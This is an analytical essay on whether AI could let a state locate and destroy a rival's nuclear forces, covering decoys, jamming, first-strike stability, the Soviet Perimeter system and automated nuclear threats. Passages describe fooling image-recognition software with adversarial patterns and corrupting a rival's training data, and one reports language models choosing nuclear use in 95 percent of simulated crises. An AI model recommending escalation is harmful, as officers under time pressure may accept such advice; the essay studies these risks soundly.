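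The published results don't show that AI can break into an isolated military system. Anyone can download and study curl's code, but the software that controls nuclear missiles is secret and may run on unusual equipment. AI can't search code it doesn't have, and an attacker would still need a spy, a compromised supplier or some other way in. But if spies stole the code, AI could do much of the work that once required scarce specialists, so more states might be able to attempt an attack. Newer military equipment may be at greater risk if it shares software with ordinary computers.

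AI also helps defenders, who already have their own code and can search it for flaws before a system enters service. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms could save staff much of the time they spend checking reports. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so the side that searches first has an advantage.

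Defenders still have to repair the flaws they find. On a nuclear system this may take a long time, because engineers have to test each change carefully in case it could prevent a launch or cause a false alarm. But even a routine update can disrupt an attacker's plans by removing a flaw that the attacker had kept secret for years. The attacker might not find out until the other side retaliated.

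## Can the side that hides its weapons keep up?

The owners of missile trucks and submarines have cheap ways to ruin a search, much as a routine software update can ruin a hacker's plan. An attacker has to complete every step of the kill chain against nearly every weapon, so the defender only has to break one step for a few of them. MacDonald thinks cheap measures could do this even against a satellite tracking system that costs a few hundred billion dollars.

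### How countermeasures break the kill chain

Camouflage and tunnels can prevent an attacker from finding a launcher. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani, a former White House technology official, suggested covering roads with netting. The netting doesn't have to be perfect, because an attacker who sees 50 covered stretches of road still doesn't know which ones have a truck underneath. Radar passes through ordinary cloth, so the nets need material that scatters or absorbs it. A tunnel blocks both radar and cameras, but attackers can watch or bomb its exits, as they did in Iran.

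Other measures make it harder to confirm what a vehicle is. Image-recognition software learns from example pictures which features distinguish a launcher, such as the spacing of its wheels. Painted patterns or metal panels that disrupt those features can make the software label a launcher as a lorry, even when a person would recognize it. Engineers design these patterns by testing many variations against the software, or a close copy of it, and keeping the ones that work. A defender without either has to guess which patterns will work, and those that fool a camera may be ineffective against radar.

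A defender can also corrupt the examples that the software learns from. Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that states could alter their missile tests when they expect rivals to be watching, so that the rivals' software trains on misleading examples. Launcher crews could do something similar by always driving with a particular escort vehicle in peacetime and leaving it behind in a war.

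Faster driving makes launchers harder to track. After 30 minutes unseen, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a region covering 16 lethal areas. At 60 kilometres an hour, the region grows to 36. But heavy trucks carrying nuclear missiles would have more accidents at that speed. Moving more often makes old sightings less useful, but each trip gives sensors another chance to detect the truck.

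Jamming hides a radar's echoes in noise. The radar's signal travels to the ground and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, whereas the jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. A fairly small transmitter on the ground can therefore interfere with a satellite hundreds of kilometres away. Jamming a place suggests that something there is worth hiding, so the defender also has to jam empty places.

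At sea, adding background noise hides a submarine from passive sonar just as effectively as quietening the submarine by the same number of decibels. A navy can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker so that searchers follow the recording instead of the real submarine.

Attacks on satellites would open gaps in coverage during which launchers could move. Lalwani considers such attacks less likely in peacetime because they would be so provocative. They also make less financial sense now that satellites are cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran compare Iridium communications satellites, which cost about $50 million each to build around 2000, with SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which cost about $250,000. A hypothetical $10 million missile would cost a fifth as much as an Iridium satellite but 40 times as much as a Starlink. Imaging satellites have become cheaper too. A French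 SPOT satellite from the late 1980s cost $200 million and showed details 10 metres across, while one of Planet's much sharper SkySats costs less than $5 million.

Cheap satellites also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites to replace the few big ones that now carry nuclear orders and warn of attacks, which would make those orders and warnings harder to disrupt.

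### What decoys do to the arithmetic

Suppose an attacker lost sight of 20 launchers ten minutes ago. As in the earlier example, it needs four warheads to cover the area each launcher could have reached, or 80 in all. If the defender adds 80 decoys that look exactly like launchers, the attacker has 100 vehicles to hit and needs 400 warheads.

Real decoys are rarely that good. Suppose software scores each vehicle by how much it resembles a launcher, and the attacker strikes every vehicle above a chosen score. With a strict threshold, the software catches 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly accepts 20 percent of the decoys. The attacker can catch more launchers by lowering the threshold, but it will accept more decoys too. If the scores for launchers and decoys follow bell curves of equal width, the results are as follows:

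| Launchers caught | Decoys accepted | Vehicles attacked | Warheads needed | Chance of missing no launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 34 | 136 | 12% |
| 99% | 58% | 66 | 264 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 87 | 348 | 98% |
| 100% (strike everything) | 100% | 100 | 400 | 100% |

Decoys can be useful even if they fool the software only one time in five, because an attacker who wants to be nearly sure of hitting every launcher still needs more than four times as many warheads as without decoys.

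An attacker who strikes everything would need 320 more warheads to cover the 80 decoys, four for each decoy. The decoys are worth buying if each costs less than four warheads and the missiles that carry them. At an assumed price of $1 million each, all 80 would cost $80 million, less than a thousandth of MacDonald's estimate for the tracking satellites.

But the trucks may be the cheapest part. Real launchers travel with support vehicles, so software trained on those convoys could easily pick out a decoy driving alone. If each fake convoy needed a few dozen people, staffing 80 of them would take thousands of soldiers. It might be cheaper to strip the real convoys down until they look like ordinary traffic.

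### Geist and Press on deception

Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI will help deception at least as much as detection. Lin (2025) reviews the book and explains Geist's two reasons for thinking that more data won't give an attacker a complete view of the battlefield.

One problem is that the data may be false. Suppose a radio intercept places a launcher at one crossroads and a radar image places it at another. Analysts need a theory about which source is more reliable to decide which to believe, and collecting more data of the same doubtful kind won't provide one. Kallenborn had earlier summed up a similar objection in War on the Rocks as "garbage in, garbage out". Geist's version is harder to answer because an intelligent enemy may be supplying the false data.

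His other reason comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks, and photographs them again later. Good algorithms can quickly match the trucks in the two pictures without trying all of the about 2.4 billion billion possible ways to match them, which would take a computer 77 years at a billion a second. The problem can become much harder with three or more pictures, especially if some trucks are missing and others are fake. New data rule out some possibilities, but they also add to the work of fitting everything together.

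Lin notes that this difficulty applies to the worst case, and that real battlefields may be easier. A computer can often find a nearly optimal answer much faster than a perfect one, and better algorithms could reduce the difficulty further. The argument is therefore weaker than the one about false data, but it still has some force for a disarming strike. A defender will try to create hard cases, and an answer that is right about 19 of 20 launchers would be excellent in a conventional war but would leave one launcher able to fire a nuclear missile.

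Geist also thinks the defender can make better use of AI because it knows its own forces. It can simulate an attack on them, try thousands of countermeasures and keep the best, while the attacker has to guess which ones it will face. Another review of the book, Karadeniz (2025), describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. In an interview published by the radio station WWNO (2023), Geist said that generative AI was making these possibilities more apparent. He also thought that tricking the United States and Russia into believing that each was attacking the other would remain difficult for the time being.

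Such a system would be most useful against an attacker who compares readings from several sensors. Suppose 80 decoys fool a radar, but a second sensor exposes 98 percent of them, leaving about two. If the defender also fakes the heat and radio signals that the second sensor detects, and it exposes only half the decoys as a result, 40 remain.

Press accepts that such tricks could fool early AI programs, but he replies that machine learning will get better at finding faint patterns as processors get faster and it trains on more data about submarines and missile units. If better training doubled the gap between the average scores of launchers and decoys in the decoy example, the software could catch 99.9 percent of the launchers while mistaking only 12 percent of the decoys for launchers. The attack would then take about 120 warheads instead of 348.

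That improvement depends on the right data. Peacetime patrols show what real launchers look like, but a defender can keep its best decoys in storage until a war, so the software may have no examples of them. The defender then risks using decoys it has never tested against the enemy's real sensors. Press's argument is stronger for habits crews can't easily hide, such as how a loaded truck climbs a hill, than for tricks the defender saves for the first day of a war.

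His other reply is that the owners of nuclear forces will lose confidence in them even if deception works, because they can't tell how good the enemy's software is. Horowitz (2026, *Texas National Security Review*) argues that states seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. A decoy programme that works but leaves its owner in doubt might therefore preserve the weapons without making this use of AI less likely.

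### Three routes to a disarming strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay that AI is unlikely to end second-strike capability, and extended the argument in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode released in March 2026. They consider whether AI could end it by helping an attacker destroy the arsenal, disable the command system or stop the missiles that survive.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a defender's best responses to an attempt to destroy its arsenal are often low-tech, so a country doesn't need AI as good as its rival's to protect its forces. Lin makes a similar point with a historical example. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew them lower and dropped chaff, strips of material that fill a radar screen with false echoes. But states don't always adapt promptly. Winter-Levy concedes that the Soviet navy was somewhat slow to respond to American submarine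 tracking, which gave the United States a temporary advantage.

The command system is also hard to eliminate. The American one is made up of more than 150 separate systems. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so an attacker gains little by knowing where they are. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the leadership. Winter-Levy considers digital attack the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker disable a command system, but thinks it might only delay a response.

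Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from tests that the other side controls. A country could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state could smuggle a bomb into enemy territory much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia.

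These arguments are persuasive about each route separately, but an attacker could use all three at once, and the effects would multiply. The following invented example shows two attacks on a force of 300 warheads:

| | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads that survive the strike | 5% | 1% |
| Survivors that launch despite the attack on command | 50% | 20% |
| Launched warheads that get past missile defences | 20% | 5% |
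| Warheads expected to arrive | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Chance that none arrives | 22% | 97% |

The stronger attack needs very good results on all three routes, though no single technology has to be perfect. The calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, but one missed submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

Even a disarming strike that misses some weapons could greatly reduce the damage from retaliation. Winter-Levy notes that US policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI could therefore make an attack more attractive to some leaders without ending the other side's second-strike capability.

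Winter-Levy also thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt. A rival can see a new missile defence system or thousands of new drones, and has time to respond. It may not notice new software that finds more in data its enemy already collects. The rival could then be vulnerable for a time without knowing it, although the software would still depend on what existing sensors had recorded.

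### The argument from a large AI lead

Govind Pimpale, the blogger cited earlier as pimpale, published a shorter version of his argument in AI Frontiers in June 2026. He thinks the requirements for a disarming strike are physically possible but have always been too expensive. His argument centres on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the cost of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still pays $1 million per missile, the attacker spends ten times as much as the defender.

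Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating design, testing and paperwork. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales. The rest, 31 to 51 percent, goes to producing and launching rockets.

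These accounts don't support a tenfold fall in costs on their own. If AI made all the research and administration free and changed nothing else, costs would still be between a third and a half of their present level. The interceptor in Pimpale's example becomes a hundred times cheaper, so nearly all the production cost would have to disappear too. Some of it might, since prices can be far higher than the cost of parts. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But much of the difference is the cost of designing and testing a product that sells in small numbers, and a state that ordered thousands could spread that cost over more units without AI.

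Even with cheap interceptors, decoys might make stopping a missile cost more than the missile itself. Pimpale gives a 55 percent success rate for current interceptors. At that rate, stopping one warhead with 99 percent confidence takes six interceptors, which would cost $600,000 at his future price. If the missile also releases one decoy that the interceptors can't distinguish from the warhead, stopping both would cost $1.2 million, which is more than the missile cost.

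Lower costs help more with searching. In the earlier example, 1,000 drones needed 250 days for a 95 percent chance of finding a submarine in the open ocean. With 10,000 drones the search would take 25 days, and with 100,000 it would take two and a half. But the drones would still be too slow to follow the submarine, so the fleet would have to find it repeatedly.

### Who would be ready first?

In his longer blog post, pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could be ready for a disarming strike in two to five years. Most nuclear forces change more slowly. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that work on the first Columbia-class submarine, the replacement for the Ohio class, formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031. Even modest changes to American warheads typically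 take a decade. The paper also warns against relying on past rates of progress. At the pace of 1994 to 2016, protein structure predictions would not have reached the accuracy of DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s.

Protein prediction is a software problem, but an attacker would also have to build and test hardware. Pimpale acknowledges that experiments will eventually limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI made design ten times faster but building and testing took as long as before, a ten-year project that was 60 percent design would still take 4.6 years. The defender wouldn't have to finish a new submarine in that time if it could add decoys, tunnels or launchers instead, and Pimpale agrees that tunnels and decoys are relatively quick to build.

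Those measures work only if the defender uses them before the attack. Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack is a surprise strike in peacetime, when Russia's and China's mobile launchers are in their garages and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and he estimates that leaders need at least 15 to assess an attack and order a response. Netting and decoys on distant roads would not protect a launcher in its garage. A state that feared such an attack would have to keep some launchers away from their bases every day, which wears out trucks and crews.

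An attacker can't rehearse the whole operation, so it can't find out how the defender would behave under attack or whether every part of the plan would work together. Suppose an AI system calculates a 99.9 percent chance of success, but there is a 5 percent chance that the defender has deceived it. If the attack would succeed only half the time when the system has been deceived, the overall chance of success is 97.4 percent, and the risk of failure is 26 times what the system calculated. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept a claim that AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons. Better AI could reduce the risk of deception, but leaders couldn't run a full-scale test to find out by how much.

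The defender can also build more weapons, but that alone is a poor response to an attacker who is improving in several areas. In the table above, an average of 1.5 out of 300 warheads would arrive after the weaker attack. For the same number to arrive after the stronger attack, the defender would need 15,000. Pimpale adds that each new silo could cost the defender more than an attacker with better AI would spend to neutralize it.

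Variety would help more, because an attacker would have to solve a new problem for each kind of weapon. Simple equipment may also help. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons are a 1940s technology that can work without modern computers or networks, so even very advanced AI might struggle to disable them. They suggest that, as an extreme measure, a weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the climate. No missile defence could stop this, but the state would also be threatening itself, and an accident could be catastrophic.

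Generous and colleagues also favour preparing many different kinds of weapons, including designs the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy. They think the country could probably always keep some way to retaliate by doing this, but they acknowledge that it could invite a destabilizing arms race.

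## When does a vulnerable force push a state to strike first or launch on warning?

A government that doubts its tunnels and decoys will work can still avoid losing its weapons by using them early. It can attack before its rival does, or fire as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles. It may do either without wanting a war. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) compares the problem to that of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, even if the other would shoot only out of the same fear.

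### The threshold for striking first

In 1988 Kent, DeValk and Thaler, in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, assessed the Soviet-American balance by comparing the cost of striking first with the potential cost of waiting and being struck. A simple version shows why sensors and accuracy matter. Suppose striking first would cost a state 80, because much of the rival's force would survive and retaliate, and being struck first would cost 100. If the state waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 100 multiplied by the chance of an attack, and striking first makes sense only if that chance is above 80 percent. In general,

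threshold = cost of striking first / cost of being struck first

If better sensors and more accurate missiles let the state destroy most of the rival's force, it loses only 30 by striking first, and the threshold falls to 30 percent. If two such states each think there is a 40 percent chance that the other will attack out of anger, by mistake or for some other reason of its own, both would strike, although neither would have at the old threshold.

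Schelling found that if both sides calculate coolly and know each other's basic risk of attacking, either both end up with a reason to attack or neither does. Fear doesn't push the chances of attack up step by step as each side worries about the other's worry. Suppose state A has a 5 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and state B has a 40 percent chance. If A's threshold for striking to protect itself is a 30 percent risk of being attacked, A will strike. B can work this out, so it will try to strike before A does. Better sensors might therefore have no visible effect on a series of crises until they push one state past its threshold.

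Fear can build gradually when warning systems are imperfect. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or miss a real attack, and adjusting it to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. A state that feels in greater danger will accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and puts its rival in greater danger.

Suppose each side responds to every extra percentage point of danger by accepting half a point more risk of attacking by mistake. A shock that initially adds two points to one side's chance of attacking then raises it by about 2.7 points in total. If each side responds with 0.9 of a point, the total rise is 10.5 points. If they respond with more than a full point, the danger keeps growing, as arms do in Richardson's model when reactions outweigh damping. Schelling noted that a state might instead become more careful, because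 a rival on higher alert is harder to surprise and attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences.

### Why leaders may still wait

A loss of 30 is an average, which could combine an 80 percent chance of losing 15 with a 20 percent chance of losing 90. A leader who cares most about avoiding catastrophe will see little difference between losing 90 and the loss of 100 that might follow from waiting, and waiting may lead to no loss at all. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet long-range force was small and vulnerable, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an attack.

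Waiting also gives leaders time to negotiate, though Schelling's analysis shows that a long crisis can undermine this advantage. In one version of his model, the two sides take turns deciding whether to attack, and each considers all the later chances the other will have to attack. A 1 percent daily risk of being attacked adds up to just over 30 percent in 36 days. If a state with a threshold of 30 percent expected the crisis to last that long, it would do best to attack on the first day. It would have a reason to wait if it thought talks would reduce the daily risk.

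Real leaders may not calculate like this. Some would refuse to start a nuclear war regardless of the numbers, while others might convince themselves that war was inevitable and that they had to act while they could.

Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the Soviet and American forces of 1988. They also warned that reducing the number of weapons could make matters worse, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more than the totals. For example, cuts would do little good if the remaining missiles were in silos and carried several warheads each, because the side that fired first would still have the advantage.

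### Firing first at sea

Conventional forces can face even stronger pressure to fire first. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, describes a battle between missile-armed fleets with a short equation:

ships lost = (well-aimed missiles − missiles stopped) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose two fleets have ten ships each. Every ship can fire two missiles and stop one, and a single hit disables a ship. If the first fleet to fire knows exactly where all its targets are, it sends 20 well-aimed missiles. The other fleet stops ten, and the remaining ten disable all its ships before they can fire. If only 60 percent of the missiles are well aimed, the other fleet stops ten of those 12, and the remaining two disable two ships. The eight remaining ships can then fire back. The table assumes their reply is perfectly aimed.

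| Well-aimed share of first salvo | Ships the target loses | Ships left to reply | Ships the first attacker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 70% | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 80% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If 80 percent of the first attacker's missiles are well aimed, rather than 50 percent, it loses no ships instead of its whole fleet. AI that helps find ships and divide missiles among them could therefore make firing first much more attractive, even with the same missiles. Surprise has a similar effect. If the target reacts slowly and stops only five missiles, a salvo that is 60 percent well aimed disables seven ships instead of two.

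When both fleets can aim perfectly, a commander who fires first loses no ships, but one who waits may lose all ten. If only these losses mattered, even a small fear of attack would justify firing first. The only reason to wait would be the wider harm from starting a war.

**Aircraft carriers.** Hughes estimates that in 1942 one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. At that rate, three carriers that surprised two would disable both without loss, but if the two attacked first, only one of the three would be left to face them. The four big carrier battles that year put 13 of the 23 carriers engaged out of action. By 1944 American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become much better at stopping attacks, so a first strike was less likely to decide a battle.

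Modern fleets put a great deal of striking power in a few ships that a small number of hits can disable. Hughes found that battles become less stable as striking power grows relative to the damage a fleet can absorb, and that having more ships was the most consistent advantage. To match a fleet twice as large, each ship in the smaller fleet would need twice the striking power, defences and ability to absorb hits.

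**Air bases.** A base can't move, so an attacker knows where to aim, and parked aircraft can't fight back. Suppose 40 aircraft share a base that can stop 20 missiles, and each missile that gets through destroys one aircraft. An attacker needs 60 missiles to destroy them all. Splitting the aircraft and defences equally among four bases doesn't help if the attacker knows which four, because 15 missiles for each base is still 60. But if the aircraft could be at any four of eight bases, the attacker would need 120. In this example, dispersal protects aircraft only if the attacker's sensors can't follow them.

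**Drone swarms.** If each ship in the original example launched ten drones instead of two missiles, only 20 percent of them would have to be well aimed to disable the whole enemy fleet. But small drones do less damage, and if disabling a ship took five hits, the required share would rise to 60 percent. A swarm can be less tempting to attack than a carrier, because its owner can lose many drones and keep fighting.

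CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* explains that the defences in these equations can include jamming and decoys as well as interceptors. The countermeasures that protect nuclear launchers can therefore also weaken a first salvo. Hughes did not expect his model to predict battles. He cites a 1990 study by T. R. Beall, which found that simple equations can reproduce past naval battles if the analyst knows who fired, when and how accurately, but that no model can predict a battle without that information. A commander who expects 80 percent accuracy but achieves 60 percent would lose six ships instead of none.

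### Launch on warning and dispersal

A state that fears a disarming strike can attack first, or it can plan to launch on warning so that the enemy's missiles hit empty silos. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) lists launch on warning as one of three kinds of nuclear strike planned during the Cold War, along with a first strike and retaliation after an attack has landed. It saw no reason to think that Russia or the United States had abandoned any of them.

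Launch on warning reduces the rival's incentive to attack but makes false alarms far more dangerous. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the report was a computer error. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that thousands of Soviet warheads were ready for use at short notice when the arsenal was at its peak.

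It isn't clear how early Russia would fire today. Its published principles allow nuclear use after reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way, which leaves room for launch on warning (War on the Rocks, *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy*). But according to a description quoted by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), leaders prepare to retaliate while the enemy's missiles are in flight and can give the order only after the first nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

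Waiting for explosions before retaliating protects against false alarms and doesn't have to mean losing every silo. If submarine-launched missiles landed after ten minutes and land-based ones after 30, Russia would have up to 20 minutes to fire the missiles the first wave hadn't hit. An attacker who could make all the warheads arrive together would remove that margin. More accurate submarine missiles make such an attack more plausible, which makes it harder for the defender to wait.

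A government can also scatter its mobile launchers and send more submarines to sea. If these forces can survive a strike, its leaders can wait out an alarm. But scattering takes time, and it may look like preparation for an attack. Suppose a rival would lose 30 by striking while the launchers are in their garages, but 80 once they have scattered. Until the move is finished, the rival's threshold for striking first is 30 percent, and it knows that the opportunity is about to disappear. Keeping some launchers away from their bases every day would avoid this deadline.

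Scattered forces are harder to command, especially if the enemy attacks communications. Leaders may therefore authorize officers to fire without further orders in certain conditions. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegating this authority makes killing the leadership less useful to an attacker, but increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

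### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which automated much of the process of retaliating without the country's leaders. Blair learned how it worked by interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details.

In a crisis, the general staff would activate the system by sending part of the launch codes to a protected radio station. Equipment there checked for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the general staff. If it detected both, it produced a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would pass over the missile fields and broadcast the order, and the nuclear missiles would fire without any action by their crews.

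The Soviet Union tested the system on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which took off and flew towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but at first they looked like an ordinary test.

Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter people controlled. Blair writes that a small team at the station had to carry out some mechanical steps and that the rest was automatic. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview published by KPBS (2009), said that Perimeter let a junior official in a bunker order a launch. Both could be true, since an official might make the final decision while the missile crews had no part in it. Accounts also differ on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed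 the system.

Thompson thinks Perimeter made the world safer overall. Soviet leaders who thought they had ten minutes to respond to a radar warning could wait to see if it was real, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. This may also help explain why they kept Perimeter secret. Although a secret system can't frighten an enemy, it could still reassure Soviet leaders, and revealing it might have helped the United States disable it.

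Blair was more worried. He thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis. Requiring several conditions before a launch reduces the risk only if they are unlikely to occur together by mistake. Suppose the explosion sensors gave a false reading on one day in 1,000 and communications failed on one day in 100. If these failures were unrelated, both would happen on the same day once in 100,000 days, or about every 270 years. But a conventional attack on command posts could cut communications and shake the ground at the same time. As accurate conventional missiles make such attacks easier, a system like Perimeter could become more dangerous without any change to its design.

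The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that fast and stealthy weapons leave a president too little time to respond, so the United States needs its own Dead Hand. Such a system could order a launch even if leaders and communications were lost, but it wouldn't protect the missiles themselves. If better sensors let an enemy destroy nearly all of them, the system would have few left to launch.

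### Decisions at machine speed

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how conventional war could create similar pressure. Armed forces want AI because it could help them act faster than an enemy can respond. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may fear that it won't have time to think carefully about nuclear weapons, so it might adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance. Time pressure also makes people more likely to rely on quick judgments and to accept a computer's answer without checking it (automation bias).

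In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer worry that each side can test its own swarm of autonomous weapons, but not how it will interact with the enemy's. If one system mistook a glint of sunlight for a missile launch, the two sides' weapons could start exchanging fire before anyone understood what had happened. This risk is often compared to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value in minutes. The market recovered, but a military exchange might kill people before anyone could stop it.

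Speed is most dangerous when each side's response is larger than the move that provoked it. Suppose each system responds with 20 percent more force than it has just faced. After 20 responses, the force is about 38 times the original. Leaders have 20 hours to stop the fighting before it reaches that level if each response takes an hour, but only 20 seconds if each takes a second. If the systems instead respond with 20 percent less force each time, the exchange dies out at any speed. Limits on how strongly a weapon can respond could therefore matter as much as limits on how fast it acts.

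Fast systems can also draw larger powers into smaller wars. Kempkey and colleagues argue that Cold War patrons could restrain their allies partly because decisions took hours and governments could deny some involvement. Autonomous weapons could weaken both safeguards, although AI might help governments manage crises.

Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that governments will automate nuclear decisions carelessly. Leaders want to control escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work. Engineers have no large datasets from real nuclear attacks, so they would have to train warning software on simulations and would struggle to prove it reliable. He expects the greatest danger early in a technology's life, when people trust it more than its performance justifies. Later they may trust it too little and miss chances to improve safety.

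*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's use of AI for nuclear operations is so far "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office tasks. Some nuclear work continues, including on protecting command systems from hackers. The more immediate risk may therefore come from conventional forces that use AI to act quickly near a rival's nuclear weapons.

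### Experiments with automated threats

A state might automate nuclear use to intimidate an enemy as well as to guarantee retaliation. A threat of nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the decision to a computer could make the threat believable, since the consequences wouldn't affect the computer's decision unless someone programmed it to weigh them. They compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to deter or answer an attack on the Soviet Union. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they explain that an automated threat could instead protect an invader.

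Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is in place.

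| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
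| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |

In their first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz told people facing the automated threat that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They removed this wording from the later experiments, which made the automated and ordinary threats more alike. In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. Still, between 42 and 47 percent supported defying Putin in either version.

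Members of Parliament became more willing to back down when the threat was automated, which is puzzling because they didn't think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought an automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The 9-point difference amounts to only about 10 or 11 people. Each politician read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

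The survey experiments measure what people say about an imaginary crisis, not what a cabinet would do. They also tell participants that the system is real and switched on. A real government making the threat would have to convince its enemy of this without revealing how to disable the system, which is a major obstacle. They don't show that leaders would be willing to give up control either, although Russia has not pledged to keep humans in charge of nuclear use.

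Wargames, such as the cyber crisis games that Schneider and colleagues ran, let people make a series of decisions. But players know that nobody will die, so they may take risks that real leaders would avoid.

This problem is greater when language models replace the players. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. A model can reach such a high rate without favouring nuclear use at each decision. If each crisis involved 20 decisions, a 14 percent chance of nuclear use at each decision would produce that rate.

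Such simulations can show how a model behaves in a particular scenario, which is useful if officers might use its advice. They can't show how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons, because a model has nothing to lose in a war. Its output may also depend on how researchers describe the game and which options they offer. In practice, the danger would be that an officer under time pressure accepts a model's advice, and testing for that requires experiments with both people and AI.

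### How better sensing can calm a crisis

The same advances that expose nuclear forces could also make false alarms less likely to cause a war. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of nights. How worried leaders should be after an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand and whether a second, independent system of the same quality also gives an alarm.

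| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one system gives an alarm | If the second system shows nothing | If the second system agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (calm period) | 9% | 0.1% | 91% |
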